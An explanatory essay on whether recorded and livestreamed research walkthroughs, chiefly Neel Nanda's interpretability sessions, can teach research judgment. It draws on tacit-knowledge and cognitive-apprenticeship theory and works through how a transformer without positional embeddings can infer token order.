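# Recorded and livestreamed research walkthroughs: can watching an expert work teach research judgment?

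## What a research walkthrough is and what it is meant to teach

A research walkthrough is a recording or livestream in which a researcher works on a problem, or reads a paper, while thinking aloud. Programmers often broadcast their work this way, but scientists and other researchers do so much less often. People who make or recommend walkthroughs hope they will teach newcomers how an experienced researcher decides what to do next, which papers and textbooks leave out.

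Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher who helped build Apple's iOS, has made three long public streams. In one he used writing to understand why he disagreed with a book, in another he read a review paper, and in the third he built a software prototype. In *Could streaming help convey tacit knowledge?*, Matuschak describes a session of more than five hours. He spent the first twenty minutes explaining the context and then worked, narrating as he went because he thought the video would be "massively less useful" without it. When he got stuck, he sometimes had to stop talking so he could think, and then resume.

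Several people who publish walkthroughs, including the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, work on AI alignment. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Nanda's recordings cover one branch of this work, mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers study a neural network's internals to work out how it computes its outputs. The network in these recordings is usually a transformer, the design behind most large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and updates those lists layer by layer. It uses the final version of each list to predict the next token. Within a layer, the attention step moves information between tokens. For each token, it assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then mixes in information from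 them in proportion to those weights. A layer usually has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different weights, and a researcher may spend a whole session working out what one head does.

### Four formats

Parker Conley's *The Best Tacit Knowledge Videos on Every Subject* (2024), a list that readers of the web forum LessWrong helped compile, includes many kinds of video, four of which are relevant here.

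In a real-time recording, the researcher starts without knowing the answer, and the video shows the work at the speed it happened, including wrong turns. For example, the mathematician Timothy Gowers spends six episodes of about an hour each on a geometry problem that looks easy but is very hard.

A livestream with chat adds an audience that can respond. Lu, Heo and Wigdor, who interviewed streamers, moderators and viewers, say that knowledge-sharing streams differ from ordinary educational video partly because they have a large simultaneous audience and live discussion. They also found that a stream is hard to turn into something useful for people who come to it later, and built StreamWiki, a tool that enlists live viewers to help. Matuschak noticed that anyone who joined his five-hour session late had missed the explanation of what he was doing, and wondered whether it would be better just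 to post the screen capture. *Towards Supporting Programming Education at Scale via Live Streaming* (2020) also compares livestreams with pre-recorded video when it examines why people stream their programming and why others watch.

In a paper read-along, someone reads a paper aloud or on screen and comments on it. The result already exists, so the viewer doesn't watch it being discovered, but the reader still has to decide which claims to believe and which parts to skip.

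In a prepared tutorial, the presenter already knows the result and how to reach it. Andrej Karpathy's course *Neural Networks: Zero to Hero*, also on Conley's list, is an example. A tutorial may well teach the subject matter better than the other formats, but it shows fewer live decisions because the presenter made most of them beforehand. The formats overlap in practice (a researcher can stream a read-along, and a stream can be watched later as a recording), so for someone who wants to learn judgment, the thing to check is whether the presenter was still making decisions during the video.

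### Tacit knowledge and research judgment

What a newcomer lacks is usually called tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully put into words. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," he wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), and his first example was a cyclist who knows how to ride but cannot say how she keeps her balance. Polanyi distinguished the things we attend to directly, which we can describe, from the things we rely on while attending to something else. We are unsure or wholly ignorant of the things we rely on, and if we turn our full attention to one of them, it loses the meaning it had as part of the whole. This suggests that people who narrate their own work will be unable to describe some of what guides them, and that trying to describe it may make it less useful to them.

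Polanyi meant his idea of tacit knowledge to cover science as well as skills like riding a bicycle. As infed's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* recounts, he counted hunches and informed guesses as part of exploratory work, and thought they need not be expressible as propositions. In a passage that Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority* reproduces, he says an apprentice who watches and imitates a master picks up rules of the art that the master himself may not know he follows. Research walkthroughs rest on the hope that viewers will pick up such rules too. But Polanyi's apprentice imitates as well as watches, and has to trust the master before being able to judge whether the master's methods are any good.

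A long essay on the blog Nintil distinguishes tacit knowledge from knowledge that someone could write down in a sentence but has not published, such as the price of a reagent or the word among insiders that a promising old paper is unreliable. Papers leave out both kinds. The essay's example is repeating an experiment from a 2019 paper on gene therapy in mice. The paper does not specify which anaesthetic to use or what the control mice ate beyond a "normal diet". An email to the authors would settle both points, but injecting a virus behind a mouse's eye takes training. A walkthrough can convey both kinds of knowledge, and a viewer who feels they learned a lot may have picked up mostly the kind that an email would have supplied.

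The skill that matters most here is research judgment, which means deciding well what to try next, how far to trust a result and when to stop. A finished paper hides most of these decisions because it presents the route that worked. One of them is how long to keep trying. The sociologist Harry Collins studied Western physicists who struggled to reproduce a Soviet measurement on sapphire, and proposed that experimenters should report how hard a result was to get. In his specimen report, which Nintil quotes, a team needs 17 months and around 165 runs for its first success, then around seven runs for most new samples. Someone who knew those figures would not give up after 30 runs. In machine learning, a researcher about to launch a long training run first has to choose short trials that would expose a mistake with little compute, but the paper will describe only the long run. A researcher who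 sees an odd bump in a plot must also decide whether it is a bug, a finding or nothing, and how long to spend investigating it.

Choosing a problem also takes judgment. *Apprentice to Genius*, a book on scientific mentors that the same essay quotes, describes young scientists absorbing a sense of what is important from their mentors' "mumbled asides and grumbled curses" over years of close work.

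### Cognitive apprenticeship

Education researchers found a version of this problem in schools, where pupils see an expert's finished text or proof but almost nothing of how the expert arrived at it. Collins, Brown and Newman (1986), in *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, based their remedy on the anthropologist Jean Lave's account of a West African tailoring shop. Apprentices there watched the masters make garments, then made them with help, then with less help. An apprentice can see how a tailor works, but reading, writing and mathematics happen largely in the head, so an expert who wants to teach them by apprenticeship must first make the thinking visible. The theory has six teaching methods.

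Collins and colleagues call modelling, coaching and scaffolding the core of the approach. In modelling, which comes first, the expert performs the task while the learners watch, and says aloud what they would normally think silently. For example, a teacher might read a text in one voice and use another to say what she thinks the author is about to argue. In coaching, the expert watches the learner and offers hints and corrections for whatever has just gone wrong. In scaffolding, the expert does the parts of the task that the learner cannot yet manage, or supplies an aid such as a cue card, and then gradually withdraws the support.

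Two further methods help learners understand their own thinking. Articulation is any way of getting them to put their reasoning into words, for instance by asking why one summary of a text is better than another. Reflection has them compare how they solved a problem with how an expert or a fellow student did, sometimes using recordings of both. In the last method, exploration, learners find and frame their own problems.

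*Cognitive Apprenticeship*, a later version of the theory published for schoolteachers by the American Federation of Teachers, describes a case of modelling that comes close to a real-time recording. The mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld had his students bring difficult new problems to class for him to solve in front of them. Afterwards he went back over the solution and pointed out where he had chosen one path over another, and why. Both versions of the theory use the term "control strategies" for choosing among possible approaches and deciding when to change them, which is much of what research judgment involves. A control strategy can be as simple as moving to another part of the problem when stuck.

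Of the six methods, a recording supplies only modelling. The expert cannot coach or scaffold because they cannot see viewers' attempts. Nobody asks viewers to explain their reasoning or to find a problem of their own. Live chat lets viewers ask why the streamer did something, but the streamer still cannot see the viewers' own work. Viewers can add some reflection by trying the problem before watching and then comparing their attempt with the expert's, but they need the discipline to do this unprompted.

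Lave thought that observation mattered a great deal because it gives apprentices a picture of the whole task before they attempt it. Collins and colleagues write that this picture organises the learner's first attempts, helps the learner make sense of the master's corrections, and guides later practice. All three uses depend on the learner practising, and the second also depends on the master giving corrections. Collins and colleagues consider it inadequate for learners to "simply watch" experts solve problems, especially in mental work, where so much of the process is hidden. They add that experts must be able to identify their own thought processes and show them to students. A narrated walkthrough partly meets that condition, to the extent that the expert can do this.

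The theory's best results do not isolate the effect of watching either. In reciprocal teaching, a method for poor readers, teacher and pupils take turns leading a discussion of a text. AFT reports that in a pilot study comprehension scores rose from 15 to 85 per cent after about twenty sessions, and stood at 60 per cent six months later. Those pupils heard a teacher model the task, but they also did it themselves with constant coaching, and they listened knowing that they would have to take a turn.

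### The case for recording research, and the doubts

The argument for walkthroughs starts from a shortage of mentors. Matuschak observes in *Domains involving tacit knowledge often rely on apprenticeship* that it is hard to learn to be a good researcher from books or explainer videos. Without a mentor, many people never learn. A mentor can take on only a few apprentices. Conley calls this a bottleneck and hopes video will widen it. People early in their careers, who have the least access to advice, stand to gain the most.

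The format best suits research done entirely on a computer, especially machine learning and data science, because most of the work is visible on the screen. Researchers could broadcast much of their ordinary work, such as annotating a paper, writing a small tool, debugging an experiment before a long run, or taking a first look at the results. Much of this would be dull, but a poker professional who narrates a game shows viewers that the decisions combine calculation and instinct, and a researcher deciding whether to believe a plot might show them something similar. A live audience could also improve the research by spotting a bug.

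Some advocates go further. Samo Burja's essay *The YouTube Revolution in Knowledge Transfer*, from which Conley took his idea, argues that a camera in the laboratory can capture what experimenters "might not know that they know". Nintil proposes that exposure to a large library of examples, each with its context, would help people become experts faster, but presents this as an untested hypothesis supported by indirect evidence.

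Conley's list is the nearest thing to such a library. It includes Nanda and Gowers, cabin-building in Alaska, and audio of board meetings at GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Contributors had to say why the person in the video was credible, but Conley told them not to let that stop them from contributing, since he wanted quantity before quality. This is a problem for Polanyi's apprentice, who must trust before he can judge. One commenter with experience at a trading firm objected to the finance entries because lucky returns can make a charlatan look skilled for a very long time.

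In a comment under his list of videos, Conley wrote that he was "still unsure of their benefit", that their appeal might be mere novelty, and that he had published the list partly to find out. In May 2026 he stopped updating a companion list of reference works, such as encyclopaedias and glossaries, because he had come to think that asking a language model was the best way to find them. His note about this change does not cover the video list, which he last updated in August 2024. Even if language models are also better at finding videos, he would still not know whether watching them helps.

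Researchers also have no access to much of their own thinking, so they can't narrate it. Narrating may distract them from the work, though people who stream video games seem to manage. Secrecy may be the hardest obstacle to overcome. Companies guard their methods and academics fear that a rival will publish first, so a researcher who wants to stream may have to pick a less important project and use different code and tools. Viewers then see good judgment applied to a problem the researcher would not otherwise have chosen, which teaches them little about choosing problems.

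Matuschak has streamed his note-writing and found that he could not mull a problem over while narrating. He felt that he was performing, and some of his half-formed thoughts suffered when he tried to make them presentable. People told him they had learned from the stream, and he half believed them, but he wondered how far they were deluding themselves and how much insight they could be getting per minute. Many of his breakthroughs have come after hours or weeks at the same obstacle, but on stream he felt pressure to get unstuck much sooner, by giving up or switching strategy. A viewer trying to learn when to give up would therefore have seen him do it too early.

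## The recordings alignment researchers have published

Alignment researchers have published few recordings of themselves at work, and Neel Nanda made most of them. His real-time recordings total about nine hours, and he has published a larger number of paper read-alongs. Other people have published talks, classes and meetings, which show parts of the research process but rarely show anyone working through a problem. Most of this material is about mechanistic interpretability, so judging walkthroughs by it largely means judging how Nanda works in that area.

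### Anthropic's informal talks

In 2021 interpretability researchers at Anthropic recorded *Transformer Circuit Videos*, a short series about their early ideas on how to reverse-engineer neural networks. They wanted to share informal thoughts with colleagues at other institutions, and expected the series to interest mainly people already thinking about the problem. They asked viewers to treat the videos like talks on early results at a research group meeting, and warned that the videos might well contain errors.

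People giving talks like these don't yet know which ideas will last. The team later replaced the first couple of videos with a more polished paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and viewers can compare the two to see what changed. But the speakers are describing earlier thinking, so the videos don't show the research as it happens.

### Nanda's read-alongs

Nanda credits the idea of reading papers on camera to Nick Cammarata, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI. Cammarata had recorded himself reading a paper and playing with its interactive graphics, in the style of a "Let's Play", a video in which someone plays a game and comments on it. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, an interview released in September 2023, Nanda recalls Cammarata saying that people liked the video and that it took trivial effort compared with writing the paper.

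Nanda's first attempt was about as simple. He sat in a call booth at a co-working space and talked through *A Mathematical Framework* until 3am, using his laptop's microphone and drawing diagrams on its trackpad. He had helped write the paper when he worked at Anthropic, and thought it was the coolest paper he had worked on, but also long, dense and at times confusing. According to Nanda's *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, he pointed out as he read which parts people underrate, which are a bit of a waste of time, and which he thinks do or do not replicate (hold up when someone repeats the work).

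Co-authors rarely publish a list of their own paper's weaker parts, and a newcomer would struggle to compile one. Nanda's list is only his own view, though, and he warned that he did not necessarily expect the other authors to agree with any specific point.

By the time of the interview, the video had around 5,000 views, and several people had told Nanda that the paper made no sense to them until they heard him go through it. These reports come from people who liked the video enough to tell him, and they are about understanding a paper, which is easier to teach than deciding what to work on next.

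Nanda recorded *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild* with three of the paper's authors, Kevin Wang, Arthur Conmy and Alexandre Variengien. *Interpretability in the Wild* came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and explains how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, works out who receives something in a sentence. If a text says that John and Mary went shopping and then breaks off as John hands some milk to someone, the model continues with "Mary" rather than "John". The paper traces this ability to a circuit, a set of components that work together, containing 26 attention heads. In the video, Nanda says he made it partly to understand the paper better himself. The four discuss the paper's main themes for nearly an hour in the first part and read through the technical details together in the second.

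In the recording, the authors could also discuss what they still didn't understand. For example, when researchers disabled some heads in the circuit, other heads took over their function. Variengien wondered whether the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and could plausibly lead the network to develop backups. Conmy mentioned that GPT-Neo, a model of the same size, seemed to have some backup heads too. This surprised Nanda, because GPT-Neo's developers had apparently trained it without dropout.

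In the comments under *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Conmy described feeding GPT-Neo ten random tokens and then the same ten again. He found four heads in one layer that attended to whatever had followed the current token the first time. Disabling one of these heads made the model's predictions worse, while disabling any of the other three made them better. But if the important head was already disabled, disabling the other three as well made the predictions worse. Conmy guessed that the model could use those three heads differently when the important one was missing. His impression was that networks trained without dropout also compensate, but less than those trained with it. Someone who read only the paper would have missed this exchange, though its most informative part was in the written comments rather than the video.

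Nanda also read *Toy Models of Superposition* with Jess Smith, who later co-wrote a replication video with him. The paper studies how a network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting the features overlap. In *A Walkthrough of Toy Models of Superposition*, Nanda says they concentrated on intuitions and high-level ideas, and he offers a second part on the details if viewers want one. Neither Nanda nor Smith wrote the paper, so viewers hear two informed readers decide what matters in it but don't learn what its authors have come to doubt.

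### The real-time recordings

Nanda published his first real-time recording on 1 November 2022, about two weeks after his first read-along. In it he investigates whether a small transformer can work out the order of its tokens when nothing in its input gives their positions. He called it "warts and all" research. In *Real-Time Research Recording*, Nanda says he hoped to show how long things take, how often they go wrong, what he keeps in his head as he works, and what being confused looks like. He chose a small question that he thought would make a good example, and would not have published the session if it had been too much of a mess.

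Nanda later published two more investigations, each in two parts. His *real-time research walkthrough* on mover heads runs for almost five hours. It is presumably about the kind of attention head that copies the right name into the model's prediction in the *Interpretability in the Wild* circuit. The other investigation, on how a one-layer language model handles balanced parentheses, lasts about two and a half hours.

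The table below lists these sessions with his main read-alongs and two other formats he tried. The dates come from Nanda's index, *Mechanistic Interpretability*.

| Subject | Published | Length | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits | 14 October 2022 | 2 h 50 min | Read-along by a co-author, alone |
| Positional information | 1 November 2022 | 1 h 38 min | Real-time recording |
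| Interpretability in the Wild | 7 November 2022 | 57 min (part 1 of 2) | Read-along with three authors |
| In-Context Learning and Induction Heads | 22 November 2022 | 1 h 4 min (part 1 of 2) | Read-along with Charles Frye |
| Toy Models of Superposition | 27 December 2022 | Not listed | Read-along with Jess Smith |
| Memorisation in GPT-2 Small | 4 February 2023 | Not listed | Advising call |
| Reverse-engineering modular addition | 12 March 2023 | 1 h 14 min (part 2 of 3) | Replication with Jess Smith |
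| Mover heads | Not listed | 4 h 59 min (two parts) | Real-time recording |
| Parenthesis balancing | Not listed | 2 h 32 min (two parts) | Real-time recording |

In the September 2023 interview, Nanda said that his channel had seven hours of research walkthroughs and that he had another sixteen hours unreleased. The positional and mover-head sessions total 6 hours 37 minutes, which fits his figure of seven. Adding the parenthesis session brings the total to 9 hours 8 minutes. The simplest explanation is that he released that session after the interview, perhaps from the sixteen unreleased hours. If so, at least thirteen of those hours may still be private.

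Neither the advising call nor the replication is real-time research, though both are easy to mistake for it. In the replication, Nanda and Smith write code to reproduce results from a paper they had written together. They train a small network to do modular addition, which is addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock. The network first memorises its training examples and only later learns a method that works on new ones, a delayed change known as grokking. In the other two parts, they work out the trigonometry the network uses and then measure how that method develops during training (Nanda, *Paper Replication Walkthrough*). The viewer sees real code and hears the reasons for each step, but the presenters already know the results they are working towards. Nanda's description of the replication as a coding tutorial seems right (*A Walkthrough of Reverse-Engineering Modular Addition*,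 2023).

Unlike the other recordings, the advising call shows what cognitive apprenticeship calls coaching, in which an expert responds to what learners have tried. Nanda gives feedback to Tessa Barton and Kushal Jain, who were in a research programme run by Redwood and were studying how GPT-2 Small memorises text. In *Mech Interp Project Advising Call*, Nanda says that detailed feedback from a more experienced researcher is one of the best ways to improve, but that he has no idea how useful it is to hear feedback meant for someone else. Viewers with a similar project might recognise their own mistakes in the call, but others would have to work out which advice applies to them.

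### What the recordings cost to make

Nanda found a way to make real-time recordings with almost no extra work, since he would have needed to do research anyway. He told people that he would spend several hours doing research in a Zoom call, which he would record and they could watch. He called this "a great productivity hack" because the appointment got him started.

He moved from solo read-alongs to joint ones for much the same reason. He turns up when he has arranged to read a paper with someone, but he is much more likely to put off talking through one alone. A guest's knowledge is a further benefit, but the appointment would help even if the guest knew nothing about the paper.

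Matuschak felt pressed to get unstuck sooner in front of an audience than he would have in private, while Nanda found that having people on the call helped him work. An audience could affect the same person in both ways, since it might make them start promptly but also give up too early. Nanda has not said whether he makes different research decisions when people are watching.

The joint recordings had technical problems. Nanda's video is missing from the *Interpretability in the Wild* session. He tried some amateur editing to shorten that recording, then asked viewers whether the editing was worthwhile. The recording with Smith had audio and connection problems, and Smith edited it. These problems still seem small compared with the effort of writing a paper.

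Nanda, the field's most prolific maker of walkthroughs, had released less than a third of what he recorded. The sixteen unreleased hours suggest that publishing was more of an obstacle than recording, though he said only that he "should really get around to putting out" the material.

### Other makers, and what exists from 2025 and 2026

The AISafety.com Reading Group has been meeting for much longer than Nanda has been recording. Its earlier guests include the alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, according to AI Safety Reading Group. The group meets online every week to discuss an article, and the host usually begins by summarising it for about half an hour. The group uploads this presentation to YouTube, according to the announcement for *AISafety.com Reading Group Session 327*, which covered Nina Panickssery's review of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds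 It, Everyone Dies*. These summaries may help someone who wants to know what an article argues. The open discussion afterwards, where participants say what they doubt and why, would teach more about judging arguments, but it isn't part of the presentation.

At least one later session, *AISafety.com Reading Group Session 328*, included some disagreement in the presentation itself. The host prepared a joint presentation with a participant who had written a substantial critique. They had worked hard to understand each other but still disagreed about the conclusion.

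The most revealing recent material comes from David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab. In a transcript of a March 2026 Bau Lab meeting, members give short updates on unfinished experiments while colleagues interrupt with questions. One member was using activation patching, in which a researcher copies a network's internal values from one run into another to learn what information they carry. In the first run, the member asked a model for a C++ function that checks whether a word is a palindrome, and in the second, for a Python function that checks whether text is in lower case. The member wanted to transfer only the goal, so that the model would write a palindrome check in Python.

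A colleague asked why the experiment changed both the task and the programming language. The member answered that if both runs used Python, the patch might just carry over a piece of Python code for reversing a word. The experiment would then appear to work even if the model had no separate representation of the goal. When pressed, the member conceded that the separation between goal and language was only a hypothesis, and that nothing in the method enforced it. Patching about 2 per cent of the attention heads did make the model start on a palindrome check, but it sometimes also went back to checking for lower case.

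The question about changing two things shows the kind of judgment that newcomers need to learn, and a reader of the finished paper might never realise that anyone had asked it. But the lab may not have meant outsiders to watch. The transcript is at a temporary web address with no stated purpose, and soon after this exchange another participant asked not to be recorded. The same doubt applies to transcripts from Bau's interpretability class. In a January session (Bau Lab, 2026), students describe a first check on whether a model has a coherent internal concept of power. A March session (Bau Lab, 2026) is a lecture on techniques that many papers use.

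At the March meeting the lab also discussed a plan to release a small trained model every month as a puzzle and invite outsiders to explain how it works. One speaker said an earlier series of such puzzles had made them fall in love with interpretability and was a good way to put reading into practice. Unlike people watching a recording, participants will have to make the decisions themselves.

Theoretical alignment researchers have published very few recordings of themselves working. John Wentworth and Abram Demski, who both work on the theory of agents, do not seem to have published any. The closest is perhaps *Live Machinery Infrastructure with Abram and Sahil*, an almost two-hour session on the website of Groundless, a group that combines philosophy with building software interfaces. It is a discussion, and doesn't show anyone attempting a proof and abandoning it. Theorists do much of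 their work on paper or in their heads, so they may have less to show on a screen, but the mathematicians who record themselves face the same difficulty.

The existing recordings are mostly about what happens inside a trained network, so they also leave out large parts of applied alignment work. *Streaming Science on Twitch*, written by a researcher who works on aligning language models, proposes that researchers stream themselves building new evaluations, analyzing training data, and trying to predict how models will improve with more computing power. These streams would show newcomers decisions that Nanda's sessions do not cover.

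### How Nanda uses the recordings now

In updated advice published in September 2025, Nanda told people entering mechanistic interpretability to spend at most a month on the basics and then learn by doing research, starting with throwaway projects of one to five days each. He recommended his research walkthroughs to show what tiny exploratory projects look like and how fast to move. He thinks researchers whose experiments run quickly should aim to make a new plot at least every few minutes.

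Beginners may find the pace hard to learn from written advice, because they can't tell whether spending an afternoon on one plot is normal. A recording gives them a pace to compare with their own. Nanda also gave explicit rules for when to stop. A researcher who has learned nothing in two hours should try another approach, and after two or three dead ends can reasonably pick another problem. These limits make sense when an experiment takes minutes and the project is for practice. They would not have suited the physicists who needed 17 months to get their first successful sapphire measurement.

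Nanda, who has made the most alignment walkthroughs, gives them the fairly modest job of showing beginners the pace and mindset of exploration before they try it themselves. He did not suggest that watching him would teach research taste, his name for the intuitions that help a researcher come up with good ideas and predict which will work. He told beginners to mostly ignore taste at first and said they would learn it much faster with a mentor. He was also unsure how to teach experiment design other than through experience, though he recommended studying the experiments in papers one admires.

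The recordings are dated in some ways. By 2025 Nanda thought that researchers who did not use language models as a core part of their coding were making a mistake. In his 2022 session, he used Copilot, which suggested code as he typed, and one viewer wished he would explain what it had filled in. A newer session from outside alignment research, cybertronai's *Session 1*, is an hour-long stream in which a researcher explains why he works on research problems with AI agents. Researchers who work this way have to decide what to delegate and when to trust the result, and Nanda's older sessions give little guidance on either.

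Viewers may also learn something different from what he intends. In the 2023 interview, Nanda described three ways he works: looking for evidence that confirms a guess, trying to break the guess, and plotting things he is curious about when he is too confused to have a guess. He said the last had been the most productive for him, and he now recommends the recordings for this exploratory work. But Garrett Baker, commenting under *Real-Time Research Recording*, drew nearly the opposite lesson. He had been multiplying matrices and making graphs without any theory of what the network was doing, and realised from watching Nanda that he needed one. Nanda replied that forming hypotheses was good advice, but that exploring without one was also valid, though harder.

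Another viewer, Logan Riggs, reported that five people had watched the session together. They kept pausing the video to predict what would come next, and they asked Nanda for a second part.

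## One recorded session, step by step

The session that Riggs's group kept pausing is Nanda's first real-time recording, on whether a small transformer can determine the order of its tokens. He found that a two-layer network can. The problem is small enough to work through in full, so a newcomer can compare his decisions with what a little mathematics would have let him predict.

### Why order is a problem for a transformer

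In the attention step, the network computes a query and a key for each token. The query represents the kind of information the token needs, and the key represents what the token can supply. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score, and the network converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. This calculation doesn't depend on the tokens' positions. Nanda told The Inside View that the network compares token 17's query with the keys of tokens 16, 15 and so on separately, and that nothing about keys 15 and 16 marks them as neighbours. Nanda notes in *Tiny Mech Interp Projects* that every earlier position is equally easy to attend to, however far back it is.

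Designers usually supply the token order themselves. A positional embedding is a list of numbers representing a position, such as third in the sequence, and the network adds it to the list for the token at that position. The network can learn these lists during training, or a designer can compute them from sine and cosine waves. Another method, ALiBi, lowers the attention score between two tokens in proportion to their distance apart. Nanda removed the positional embeddings without replacing them.

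He then trained the network to output the previous token at each position. If the input is "red, green, blue", the network should output "green" when it reaches "blue". The answer is already in the input, so the network only has to find it and needs no knowledge of language. Many real language models rely on the same operation for their induction heads, which continue repeated phrases. When the name "Neel" comes up again, an induction head finds the token that followed it the first time and predicts that token. This works only if an earlier layer has copied information about each token to the next position.

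A single attention layer without positional information can't do the task. At "blue", it receives the same three tokens whether the sequence is "red, green, blue" or "green, red, blue". It gives each token the same weight in both cases, so it must produce the same output, but the correct answers are different. A second layer can help only if the first passes on something that depends on the order.

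### How a network can count

Causal attention lets each token use only itself and earlier tokens, so order matters. When "green" comes second, the network can combine it with "red", but when it comes first, only "green" is available. The number of tokens visible from each position therefore equals that position, and the network can find the position if it has some way to measure that number.

Suppose that a head in the first layer gives every visible token the same score. The weights add up to 1, so at position n each token gets a weight of 1/n. Suppose also that the first token is distinctive, perhaps because it is a special marker that starts every sequence, and that the head copies a 1 from it and a 0 from every other token. The head's output at position n is then

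1 × (1/n) + 0 × (n − 1)/n = 1/n.

This value, 1/n, is 0.25 at position 4 and 0.20 at position 5. The network's next step, a feedforward step often called the MLP, processes each token separately and can convert 1/n into a more convenient form of n. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that a first layer with suitable weights can recover every token's position.

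The second layer can then use the positions to attend one place back. One way to build such a head by hand is to have the first layer store both j and j² for the token at position j. The query at position n can then produce this score with the key at position j:

−c(j − (n − 1))² = −cj² + 2c(n − 1)j − c(n − 1)²

Here c is any positive number. The score is highest when j is n − 1, the previous position, and lower by c at the positions on either side. The final term is the same for every j, so it has no effect on the weights. Each of the other two terms multiplies something stored in the query by something stored in the key, which attention can compute. If c is 5, the previous token gets almost 99 per cent of the weight. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* proves more generally that once a first layer has recovered the positions, later layers can make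 attention depend on the distance between tokens.

The weakness of this method is that neighbouring positions become harder to tell apart as n grows. The signals at positions n and n + 1 differ by 1/n − 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n(n + 1)), which shrinks roughly as 1/n².

| Position n | Signal at n | Signal at n + 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2500 | 0.2000 | 0.0500 |
| 10 | 0.1000 | 0.0909 | 0.0091 |
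| 50 | 0.0200 | 0.0196 | 0.0004 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

The difference shrinks about 500-fold between positions 4 and 100. According to *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024), a network that relies on this signal for induction heads needs rapidly growing parameters to attend one place back in longer sequences. Its theory therefore predicts that networks without positional embeddings will be worse at extending the skill to sequences longer than those they trained on.

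A trained network can reduce the problem by giving the first token a higher score. If the first token gets ten times the weight of any other, the signal at position n becomes 10/(n + 9), and the difference between positions 50 and 51 is about 0.0028, seven times what equal scores would give. So finding unequal attention in a trained network doesn't disprove the counting explanation, which only requires the first token's share to keep falling as more tokens arrive.

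The network may not need a distinctive first token. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) analyses untrained networks, whose weights are random. Their attention scores are all close to zero, so attention is spread almost equally over the m tokens up to position m, and the output there is close to an average of m random vectors. Averages over more vectors vary less. Chi and colleagues derived a variance of d²σ⁴/m, where d is the length of each token's list of numbers and σ is the standard deviation of the starting weights. A later layer could estimate the position from how spread out the output's numbers are.

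This signal survives when the transformer rescales each token's numbers to a standard spread, because the network first adds the attention output to the token's original numbers, whose spread is the same at every position. In the settings Chi and colleagues simulated, the attention output accounts for over 99 per cent of the combined variance at position 1 and about 32 per cent at position 512. When they trained a network on real text, its lowest layer behaved much as the theory predicts, but its higher layers did not.

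*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) proposes that position can instead be recovered from how similar the vectors are to each other. An average over the first five tokens shares four tokens with an average over the first four, so the two averages are very similar. If the token vectors are unrelated and equally long, the cosine similarity of the two averages (a measure that is 1 for vectors pointing the same way) is √(4/5), or about 0.89. The similarity is only about 0.71 for averages over the first four and the first eight tokens.

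They trained six-layer networks on tasks such as reversing a string of digits, and measured how often nearer positions had more similar vectors. Before any attention, this was true about half the time, the rate expected by chance, but in most networks it rose above 80 per cent after one layer. Vector size indicated position less reliably in the trained networks, and in one example the usual order had reversed by the last layer. This is good evidence that variance is not the whole explanation. But a researcher's ability to recover positions from similarity does not prove that the network does so.

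### What was already known

Seven months before Nanda's recording, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, had trained much larger language models without positional embeddings. Their largest had 1.3 billion parameters and reached a perplexity of 13.10, compared with 13.05 for the same model with learned positional embeddings and 12.51 with ALiBi. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each next token, so lower is better. Leaving out positional information made the models worse every time, though usually by very little.

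To test whether the large model had recovered the positions, Haviv and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts a token's position from the model's internal values. The probe did no better than chance at the first layer but could detect position within four layers. By the middle of the network, it did about as well as on a model with learned embeddings. Its predictions became less precise later in the sequence, which Chi and colleagues attribute to the flattening of the 1/m curve.

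Haviv and colleagues also tested whether the model used this information. When they shuffled the tokens preceding a randomly chosen token, the model's average loss (its prediction error) on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. This is stronger evidence than the probe's result, because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use.

They suspected that causal attention made this possible, since a model can work out a token's position by counting the tokens before it. They tested this on a model that fills in missing words and can attend to tokens in both directions. Its perplexity was 147.18 without positional information and 4.06 with learned positional embeddings. A commenter on Nanda's post guessed that his network would also fail without causal attention, and Nanda agreed, because everything would then be symmetric.

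Nanda did not know about this paper when he made the recording. Arthur Conmy skimmed the video, found no mention of the paper, and linked to it in the comments. Nanda replied that someone had also pointed it out on Twitter. He would have learned from a literature search that the answer was probably yes, but not whether two layers were enough or how such a small network does it, since Haviv and colleagues offered the counting explanation only as a conjecture. Skipping the search did little harm on a problem this small, and it let viewers watch someone who didn't know the answer. It would be a bad habit to copy on a project lasting months.

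### The decisions in order

In the 2023 interview, Nanda described three ways of working (confirming a guess, trying to break it, and exploring without one), which are useful labels for what he did in the recording. He calls the third gaining "surface area", a term he explained to Garrett Baker in the comments under the recording. Having surface area means having some model of the problem, even a poor one: a list of things that seem confusing, some ideas that might help, and some places to look next. Nanda asks himself whether he has any surface area on a problem and, if not, what would give him some.

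He made the first decision, which question to study, before the session began. He was writing an interpretability library, then called EasyTransformer, and wanted to try it out and produce a demonstration. He gives this reason in his post and says he also wanted a good example to record. Viewers therefore know why he chose this question, but neither reason would help them choose a question for its scientific importance.

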